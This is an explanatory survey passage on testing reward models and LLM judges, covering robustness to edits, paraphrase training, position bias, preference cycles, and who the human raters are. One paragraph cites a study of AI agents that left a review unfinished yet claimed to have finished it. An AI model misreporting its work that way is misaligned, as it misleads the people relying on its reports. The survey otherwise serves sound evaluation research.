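| One detail of the prompt changed | 66.2% | 78.9% | 98% |
| Fewer processing steps, so lower image quality | 76.8% | 80.5% | 84% |
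| Weaker generator, same first frame | 69.2% | 76.3% | 98% |
| Weaker generator | 82.4% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Weakest generator | 72.9% | 81.6% | 100% |

The first two changes reuse frames from the original, so each frame looks fine on its own and only the order or timing is wrong. On both, the median model scores below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers count a tie as a wrong answer, reasoning that people can see the difference. One model produces only ten distinct scores and ties on 61% of all pairs. Without the ties, the medians rise to 53.1% for shuffled segments and 54.2% for held frames, so the typical model is close to guessing. One model tended to score the stuttering version higher, choosing the original in only 39.9% of the pairs it didn't tie.

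The human score was perfect but covered only 45 pairs, so the true rate could be about 94%, which is still far above any of the models on shuffled video. Showing the models more frames raised their average accuracy on shuffled video by only 1.5 points, and the best result was 66.1%. Two general-purpose models used as judges, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 58.9% and 57.1%, but neither is among the strongest models of late 2026.

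Existing benchmarks had not revealed this. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy on shuffled video and scores on five published benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to 0.37, though nine models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The preference benchmarks among them pair videos from different generators, and some generators are much better than others. Li, He and colleagues wrote a rule that predicts preferences using only the identities of the two generators, not the videos themselves. It predicted 74% to 78% of human preferences on three benchmarks, and on each it beat the reward model with the highest average on IsoVRBench. A video reward model can evidently do well on these benchmarks by recognising the generator, much as a text model could do well on the mathematics pairs by finding the box.

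### Optimal and pessimal tokens

When responses are very short, researchers can test every possible response instead of choosing which edits to try. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten scalar reward models, including six of the seven in reWordBench. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, such as a word, part of a word or a piece of code, and each vocabulary has roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

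Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One had "love", "wonder" and "hope" among its top words and gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words about violence. The other ranked "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that the models learn to penalise these words themselves because they appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that raters reject.

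The researchers compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million votes from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.29 between a model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model and the visitors put two randomly chosen items in the same order about 65% of the time, while two models did so about 78% of the time. "Black people" ranked around 203rd among visitors and 6,591st on average among the models, out of more than 7,000 items. Some mismatch is expected because the visitors saw pictures, answered a slightly different question and weren't a representative sample, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

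Christian and colleagues also changed the prompt. The models did well on an invariance test, giving highly correlated scores when the prompt asked for the "best" thing instead of the "greatest". When it asked for the "worst" thing, the scores changed as they should, with negative words scoring higher than positive ones.

The framing also affected how finely the models distinguished between words. When the prompt asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models' scores depended more on how positive a positive word was than on how negative a negative word was. When it asked for the worst thing, five models showed the reverse. Christian and colleagues compare this to how people pay more attention to good features when choosing an option and to bad features when rejecting one. They worry that because raters normally pick the better response, reward models may learn to make only coarse distinctions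 among harmful responses.

The researchers found it notable that the scores for "best" and "worst" were not mirror images. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a fragment of code is a bad answer to both questions. Evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible" are more suspicious because they scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After allowing for how positive or negative the words were, this held for two models with the "best" prompt, five with "greatest" and eight with "worst".

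A policy rarely gives one-word answers, and the training data contains few of them, so these scores may not reflect how the models rate full responses. But they do show that ten models near the top of the same leaderboard aren't interchangeable.

### Training reward models to ignore wording

The most direct remedy is to train on paraphrases. Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each response in HelpSteer2 and added a penalty whenever the reward model scored the original $y$ and the paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ differently. With $s$ for the human score, the loss for each response is

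$$(r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 10 made the penalty for inconsistency ten times as heavy as the penalty for missing the human score by the same amount. The table compares the result with standard training.

| RewardBench category | Original pairs, standard | Original pairs, paraphrase-trained | Edited pairs, standard | Edited pairs, paraphrase-trained |
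|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases raised accuracy on edited pairs by three to four points in three categories, even though most of the edits were nothing like paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by two to six points. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the drop caused by editing roughly halved on hard chat, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but more than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, the drop shrank only for that reason, and the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on both sets. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on edited pairs is the better guide to quality, because a model can score highly on the originals by exploiting their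 quirks. The boxed answers support this argument for mathematics, but there is less reason to dismiss the losses in other categories.

They also used both reward models to select responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. A related method then trained the language model on the selected responses. Across the two methods, an LLM judge preferred the responses obtained with the paraphrase-trained reward model in up to 59% of cases. When the researchers kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the figures were 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings, with 100 to 250 pairs in each. The 52% figure is indistinguishable from an even split. No people judged these responses, and the LLM judge was the same model that had written the training paraphrases.

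Paraphrase training teaches only invariance. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to teach sensitivity as well, with a method called Crome. A language model first lists the qualities that ought to matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse, which produces a preference pair that differs mainly in that quality. To teach invariance, the researchers take two responses and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither response answers it, so the correct label is a tie, however much they differ in length or style. For a tied pair whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

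$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right], \quad\text{where } \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

The training loss for a pair of responses labeled as a tie is smallest, at 0.69, when their scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance. However, it counts as substance only the qualities that a language model lists as relevant, and some raters may care about features missing from that list.

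Crome raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model that compares responses in pairs to 87.8%, from 81.2% with standard training. Accuracy rose eight to ten points in every category except ordinary chat, where it fell slightly. The results were less even for other models. With Bradley–Terry scoring, for example, Crome reached 65.8% on hard chat, below the 69.2% of an earlier method called RRM. Because Wu and colleagues had not yet released reWordBench, Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt 23 of its edits, and the pairwise model beat the alternatives on 21 of them. But its accuracy was still about 20% lower on edited pairs than on the originals, compared with 22% lower for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to the edits remained.

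The Crome experiments also support training for both properties. Every version of Crome trained with tied pairs was more robust than one trained only on the pairs that teach sensitivity. When Crome and a standard reward model each chose the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the standard model's 22%, with ties in the rest.

Li, He and colleagues tried a similar remedy for video, training a small reward model on 160,000 of their automatically constructed pairs and no human preferences. The model was 84.9% accurate on shuffled video, but its training pairs included the same kind of shuffling, so this shows only that it can learn the skill. It beat a similar model trained on human labels by 3.8 points on one benchmark of human preferences and lost by 1.7 to 5.2 points on three others. The researchers then used each reward model to train a video generator.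 People preferred the videos from the generator trained without human labels in 56% of 240 direct comparisons, but their repeated judgments of the same videos agreed only weakly (kappa 0.26).

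## Do a reward model's judgments fit together?

Researchers can also test consistency without changing the responses. They can repeat a comparison, swap the order of the two responses, or compare three or more responses to see whether the verdicts form a cycle. They can also change the form of the question, for example by asking for a score for each response and then for a choice between them. A generative reward model can fail all four checks.

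A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so it always passes the order and transitivity checks. The repetition check also tests little, because the model computes its score without random sampling. A program that scored responses by counting their commas would pass all three checks, so passing them is no evidence of quality.

A reward model's score can still depend on where something appears within a single response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the position of the correct answer among the options of multiple-choice questions in the text that reward models scored. Every model tested favoured some positions over others, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

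### Repeating the question

A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's answers are. At zero, the model takes the most likely word each time.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three LLM judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. They treated the three runs as three raters and computed Krippendorff's alpha. In one task, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In the other, they picked the better conversation in MT-Bench or called a tie.

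| Judge | Alpha between runs, summaries | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Different people judging the MT-Bench conversations had an alpha of 0.48, so even the most consistent judge agreed with itself only slightly more than people agreed with each other. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the conversations. Even if two of the three runs matched on all the remaining conversations, any two runs would agree only 74% of the time on average.

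Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. This is thin evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that turning it off hurts accuracy.

Newer judges can be much more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents that had left a review unfinished admitted this, failed to mention it or claimed to have finished. All eight repeated verdicts matched in 91.1% of the 774 cases. But sorting reports into three categories may be easier than choosing between two good answers.

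Repeatability also depends on how the judge is configured. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines the LLM judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers to difficult prompts. When the researchers repeated a run without changing anything, the outcome differed on 2.0% of prompts under the most stable configuration and 21.2% under the default. Averaging removes much of this noise for someone who only wants to rank chatbots, but it doesn't help a developer who acts on single verdicts, for example to flag responses for safety review.

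### Swapping the responses

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which a judge reverses its verdict when the two responses swap places. Choosing at random would give a flip rate of 50%, and always picking the first response would give 100%. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, their flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

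Some of these reversals may not be caused by order. If a judge changes 20% of its verdicts when the researcher repeats the same prompt, a 20% flip rate after swapping the order is not evidence of position bias. A swap test therefore needs repeated runs in the same order for comparison.

Models trained specifically as reward models have the same problem as those four general-purpose judges. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports results for a generative reward model called RRM-7B on pairs that test how well responses follow instructions. Changing the order of the responses moved its accuracy from 75.8% to 29.6%. The average is 52.7%, barely better than guessing, so a test in only one order could have made the model look either good or terrible. The paper's own reward model, trained on randomly ordered pairs,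 was much less sensitive to order.

A judge's verdicts can be very repeatable and still depend on the order of the responses. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges at temperature zero, with any built-in reasoning turned off. The median flip rate for 16 of them was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder questions of JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repetition score on MT-Bench, 0.992 out of 1, but also the strongest position bias. When it judged, the share of comparisons won by the first response was 19 points from the expected 50%.

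However, ties can distort that measure of position bias, because a judge that often calls ties will pick the first response less than half the time even if it ignores order. This probably explains the result for Llama 3.3 70B. Its rate of picking the first response was 5.7 points away from 50%, but it reversed only 7.7% of its verdicts when the responses were swapped. Without ties, it would have had to reverse at least 11.4%, because a judge that prefers the same response in both orders gives each position one win. Ties may also explain some of the bias that Norman and colleagues measured in other judges.

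Accuracy is a poor substitute for the flip rate because a verdict that changes from right to wrong cancels out one that changes from wrong to right. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) swapped the order of the answers shown to three judges and found that accuracy changed by only 0.5 to 2 percentage points, but a much larger share of verdicts could have changed.

### Cycles

Jahan and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a judge ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. Their dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. GPT-4o's judgments formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout's in 12.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 15.3%.

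Random guessing would produce cycles 25% of the time, because three comparisons without ties have eight possible outcomes and two of them are cycles. This baseline rises to 50% if the researchers count only cases where the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Jahan and colleagues call the other cases untestable because they cannot produce a cycle. For example, if B beats both A and C, there is no cycle whether A or C wins the third comparison. All three judges had cycle rates well below both baselines.

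The judges' cycle rates differed by a factor of three, but all the judges matched human preferences on 68% to 69% of pairs. Transitivity was therefore a poor guide to which of these judges agreed best with people.

Position bias can make a judge look more transitive. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mistral-7B's verdicts were free of cycles in 95.1% of sets of five summaries, compared with about 12% for guessing, but only 59.9% of its verdicts stayed the same when the two summaries swapped places. A judge that always picked the first summary would produce no cycles if the researchers showed every pair in the order of one fixed list, because it would rank the summaries in that order.

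When the same model reasoned step by step before answering, the cycle-free share fell to 64.7%. Most of the other models, all from 2024 or earlier, also became less transitive. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning introduces a different standard for each comparison.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

If three responses are about equally good, random variation will sometimes produce a cycle. To find out whether noise is the whole explanation, researchers ask each question many times and estimate $p_{AB}$, the probability that the model picks A over B. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that

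$$\text{if } p_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{BC} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

Suppose a reward model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model meets this requirement because the gaps between scores add up, and here it predicts 78%. If the true figure were 55%, the reward model's majority choices would still rank A first, B second and C third, but they would violate the requirement. No single set of scores with independent random errors from the same distribution could produce those three percentages.

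Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether language models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. They showed seven models every pair from sets of 50 items and asked which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life. They used four wordings, presented each pair in both orders, and measured how far the models' probabilities fell short of the requirement. In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfall was larger than noise around a single ranking would produce. The violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed.

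For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues argue that such cycles arise because the model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, in which each answer comes from one ranking drawn at random. In most combinations, the mixture predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did.

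Some errors follow a pattern, most clearly in the city comparisons. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put it 41st and two less common rankings put it third. Violations were more than twice as frequent in triples that included Denver as in the average triple.

The mixture doesn't explain all the results. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, it reduced to a single ranking even though the earlier test had ruled out noise around one ranking. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred.

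A test of moral choices two months later found less support for a mixture. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, there were 60 sets of choices in all. The researchers read each probability directly from the model's first output token instead of estimating it from repeated answers. They then checked each set against three standards:

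- In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking of the principles agreed with every choice at least half the time. Coin tosses would pass this test only about 0.24% of the time.
- In 8 sets, one ranking agreed with every choice at least 90% of the time.
- In 13 sets, the probabilities could have come from a mixture of rankings.

The last result is a problem for Chawla and colleagues' explanation. A Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to drawing rankings at random, so Chawla and colleagues' mixtures are all special cases of the kind that Wasson and colleagues tested. This means none of these mixtures could reproduce the other 47 sets exactly.

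But the mixture test is very strict. It requires, among other things, that $p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC}$ be at most 1. A model with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 would fail, although its choices almost always follow a single ranking. Failing the test doesn't show that a mixture would be a bad approximation. Chawla and colleagues claimed only that mixtures predict better than a single ranking.

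Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can make a model's judgments look more consistent than they are. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the 50% test and the mixture test. For three of those four, the resulting ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. Chawla and colleagues' mixture doesn't account for wording or presentation order, so some of its rankings may reflect how they asked the question.

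Both studies are evidence that some inconsistencies are more than noise around one scale, but the evidence that one model contains several coherent rankings is weaker. The studies cover language models in general, and neither tests reward models or judges of chatbot responses. Wasson and colleagues also turned off reasoning, which might have changed the models' choices.

### Asking in different forms

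A judge can give the same verdict every time a question is repeated and still contradict itself when the form of the question changes. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that judges' scores for separate responses often conflict with their choices between the same responses. One reason is that a coarse scale loses information. A judge might score two responses 4 out of 5 and still consistently choose one in a direct comparison.

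Another check is to ask the opposite question. A judge that picks A as the better summary should pick B as the worse one. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B did this for 48.9% of summary comparisons, about as often as if it had guessed, while DeepSeek-chat-v2 did it for 84.9%.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used prices to make the comparison more exact. They gave six models a description of what someone wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They asked the models for the most that person would pay for an item and, separately, how much the second of two offers would have to change in price to make the person indifferent between them.

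Suppose the model values one flight at \$400 and another at \$450. If their prices are \$300 and \$380, the first is worth \$100 more than it costs and the second \$70 more. When the model compares the two offers directly, its answer should be that the second would have to be \$30 cheaper to be as good a deal as the first. The researchers asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation would not count as a contradiction.

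The two kinds of question gave significantly different answers in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, they clearly favoured opposite offers. Even the best single set of values left typical errors of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

Counting statistically significant differences is a misleading way to rank the models, because noisy answers make contradictions harder to detect. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant differences but the largest errors on hotels. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so nobody knows whether the models were less consistent than the customers they stood in for. They also note that they did not test reward models, although developers combine scores and choices in a similar way when building them.

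Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) did compare two kinds of reward, both from the same language model, in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their model wrote responses, scored them as a judge, and then trained on the resulting preference pairs by the direct method of Rafailov and colleagues. The model's verdicts as a judge are its generative reward. The training method also defines an implicit reward, which is higher the more likely a response has become relative to a reference version of the model:

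$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and reference models assign to the response, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Over three rounds of training with Mistral-7B, the response with the higher reward differed between the two rewards on 48% to 52% of pairs.

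The two rewards conflicted about half the time, as often as two unrelated coin tosses would differ. The main cause may be the judge, which was only about 50% accurate on benchmark pairs. If one reward is right half the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the other's, the two will conflict on half the pairs however accurate the other is.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the two rewards to agree and used only the pairs on which the two agreed. After three rounds, the new model had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.9% against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by a GPT-4 model, compared with 10.7% for the original method. The new method also corrected for length and averaged over prompts and orders, so consistency may account for only part of the gain. Leaving out the training for agreement in the last round lowered the win rate by 2.2 points, and leaving out the selection of pairs lowered it by 2.5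 points.

The rewards were also more accurate on pairs where they agreed. We would expect this if both carry some information and make different mistakes. For instance, if one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent, they will be right on 78% of the pairs where they agree.

### When coherence and agreement conflict

A reward model can also produce a cycle because it has learned its raters' preferences correctly. Suppose one rater prefers response A to B to C, a second prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

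| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, two to one |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, two to one |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, two to one |

Each rater's preferences are transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

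Any ranking must contradict at least one majority. The ranking A, B, C matches two raters on A versus B, two on B versus C and one on A versus C. That is five of the nine individual judgments, the most any ranking can match. A generative reward model whose verdicts form the same cycle as the majorities matches six of the nine. If the developer trained it to avoid cycles, its agreement with these raters would fall from 67% to at most 56%.

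The agreement ceiling for these judgments is also 67%, because it is calculated as if a model could pick the majority label on each pair separately. A scalar reward model can't reach that ceiling, and Bradley–Terry training wouldn't even produce one of the rankings that match five judgments. Each response wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are equal and the model would predict an even split on every pair.

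## Who are the raters, and whose views do reward models match?

A reward model learns from human raters' labels, and the test labels that count as correct usually come from the same pool of raters. In that case, high agreement shows only that the model matches that pool, which may be a few dozen people hired by a company.

### Three rater pools

The table describes three well-documented pools of raters: the contractors who labelled training data for InstructGPT, the crowdworkers who labelled Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the participants in PRISM, a public dataset of scored conversations.

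| | InstructGPT | Anthropic | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 40 | About 30 regular workers, plus a larger group with occasional tasks | 1,500 |
| Origin | Ten nationalities among survey respondents, led by Filipino, Bangladeshi and American | Mostly US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | Born in 75 countries |
| Language | Mostly English | English | English only |
| Education | 89% of 19 respondents had a degree | 71% of 28 regular workers and 64% of 115 others had a degree | More educated than the public |
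| Pay | 89% of respondents called it fair | Well above California's minimum wage | £9 an hour |
| Selection | Screening test | Spot checks of writing | Quotas by country |

Only 19 of the InstructGPT contractors answered OpenAI's survey, so the 22% who were Filipino were probably four people. Later accounts have misreported the results. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) places 53% of the contractors in Southeast Asia, but that number comes from a question about ethnicity, which apparently had no South Asian option for Bangladeshis. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the pool as almost half American and a third Filipino, although the table they reprint shows 17% and 22%. Stiennon and colleagues surveyed 21 contractors from OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, who were more likely to be White and American than the InstructGPT respondents.

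InstructGPT was shaped by the preferences of researchers and customers as well as contractors. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the researchers wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases, and that OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. Those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, so they leaned towards the company's own networks. The researchers also instructed contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. A contractor who followed the instructions at both stages could therefore prefer different responses at each.

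Anthropic's data came from a much more concentrated group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data when the team reviewed its most active workers. If that share held for all 162,000 or so comparisons, each of the 20 made about 6,500 judgments on average, enough for a reward model to learn a lot about their individual preferences. If the developer splits the comparisons at random into training and test sets, the same people appear in both, and part of the test score reflects how well the model fits those preferences. InstructGPT's reward models were about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the choices of raters whose data they hadn't been trained on.

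Anthropic had also tried international workers on Mechanical Turk, but dropped them because spot checks suggested lower quality, though it didn't study this systematically. Of the 143 people who answered its survey, two identified as Hispanic or Latino, compared with nearly one in five Americans. The workers mostly used their own idea of what was helpful or harmful. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work.

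*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) aimed to include a broader range of raters. The researchers recruited participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They ran separate studies in 33 countries, set quotas to get a similar number of people from each world region, and matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Participants chose their own topics, including subjects on which people in their community disagree, and scored responses from 21 language models without guidelines on what makes a response good. Each person gave about 46 scores on average, so no small group dominates the data.

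PRISM's sample still leans White and Western. The British and American samples each needed at least 300 people, so the two countries account for around 40% of participants. Because participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM provides little evidence of how often two people agree on the same response.

Before the conversations, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they cared about different qualities in a model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. This suggests that the choice of raters matters less for a question about chemistry than for one about abortion, though people who all want accuracy can still disagree about which answer is accurate.

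Outsiders cannot fill in a table like the one above for most commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about the raters for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work. González Barman and colleagues note that ChatGPT users in 193 countries could rate its answers by early 2024, which probably widened the pool of raters. But users choose whether to give feedback, and those who do may be younger, better educated or more opinionated than the rest. Outsiders would also need to know how much weight this feedback gets compared with paid raters' labels.

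### Screening for agreement

Developers often choose raters partly by how well they agree with the developers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, with a pass mark of about 75% agreement with the researchers' own answers. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, with a pass mark of about six. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. OpenAI used this last question to build a varied team because it couldn't legally hire by demographic group.

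*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that it is common to keep only raters who agree closely with experts. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), for example, used a strict qualifying round, open to experienced workers in five English-speaking countries. Fifty-six people passed by disagreeing significantly with other workers on no more than 20% of items and staying within one point of one of the paper's authors on each of 17 test items.

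Testing candidate raters on how often they agree with the researchers removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones with different tastes. Suppose half of all preference pairs have an obvious winner. On the other half, 70% of candidates always prefer the shorter response and 30% always prefer the longer one. Two random candidates will agree on 79% of pairs. If the researchers prefer shorter responses, the first group will match them on every pair and the second on only half. A pass mark of 75% then excludes everyone who prefers longer responses, and agreement among the remaining raters rises to 100% without anyone becoming more careful.

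A reward model that learns the remaining raters' preferences will also score 100% on their labels. It would score 85% on labels from the original candidates and 50% on labels from the people who failed the test. The published figures would not include these lower scores, because the people who failed never label anything.

Screening raters doesn't always raise agreement. OpenAI's second group of InstructGPT raters did not take the screening test, yet they agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened group did. Anthropic's figures are more consistent with screening raising agreement. Anthropic did not select workers by agreement, and they matched its researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for the screened contractors in OpenAI's summarisation project. But Anthropic's workers rated open-ended conversations, which are probably harder to judge than summaries,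 so the lack of screening may explain little of that gap.

Anthropic's team did not use agreement as a measure of quality because a cut-off would have penalised workers who often raised difficult topics and produced some of the most useful data. Workers held conversations with the model and chose between two responses at each turn. When other workers reviewed those choices, agreement tended to be lower for people who often raised difficult topics, because the responses were harder to tell apart.

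Showing candidates some pairs twice is a better way to detect carelessness, because people who like longer responses would repeat their choices and pass.

### How average accuracy hides a minority

Even a pool that includes a minority can produce a reward model that ignores it. Suppose 90% of raters belong to one group and 10% to another. Members of each group always agree among themselves, but the two groups prefer different responses on 40% of pairs. A model that always sides with the larger group will have these scores:

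| | Larger group (90%) | Smaller group (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the larger group | 100% | 60% | 96% |
| Sides with the smaller group on a quarter of disputed pairs | 90% | 70% | 88% |

The model is 96% accurate on average, but it wrongly predicts the smaller group's preference on every disputed pair. Making it slightly more responsive to that group lowers its average accuracy by eight points, so a developer who picks the model with the best average will pick the one that doesn't reflect the minority's views. Recruiting more raters from the smaller group doesn't change which model scores highest until they supply half the labels.

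Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal the problem, but the developer has to record who gave each label and collect enough labels from small groups. In a random test set of 1,000 labels, only about 100 would come from the smaller group, so the 60% accuracy for that group would have a standard error of about five points. In Omar and colleagues' test on conversation safety, most of the models that passed for the whole pool failed for one group.

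### Reward Model Perspectives

When a reward model's raters are unknown, researchers can still compare its scores with the opinions of different groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) makes this comparison for seven open reward models. Its main source of opinions is OpinionQA, 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with the answers broken down into 60 demographic groups. One question is how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years, with options from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen".

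The reward model scores each option $c$ as a response to the question $q$. A softmax function, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Elle treats these probabilities as the model's opinion and measures how far they are from the share of a group that chose each option. For ordered options, it uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how many steps along the scale. Dividing this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score between 0 and 1, which is averaged over all questions.

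Suppose a model gives the four options about robots scores of 1, 2, 1 and 0. These scores convert to probabilities of 20%, 53%, 20% and 7%. If a group's answers were 10%, 40%, 35% and 15%, the distance would be 0.41 out of a possible 3, and the alignment would be 0.86.

On PRISM, where the options are competing chatbot responses with no natural order, Elle used a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance. Alignment with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a 7-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model. Alignment varied much more between reward models than between demographic groups.

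But the models tended to put the groups in the same order. In OpinionQA, the best-matched groups included people from the American South, people with less formal education and people with incomes below \$30,000. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. Elle tested the consistency of the order with a Friedman test, which checks whether the models' rankings agree more than random rankings would. The statistic was 295.7 (p < 0.001), and the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.67.

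The Friedman statistic and the average rank correlation are equivalent here, since with seven models and 60 groups, a statistic of 295.7 implies an average correlation of 0.67. The models agreed closely on the order of income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), but much less on education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). On PRISM, the correlations within each category were lower, from 0.08 to 0.66.

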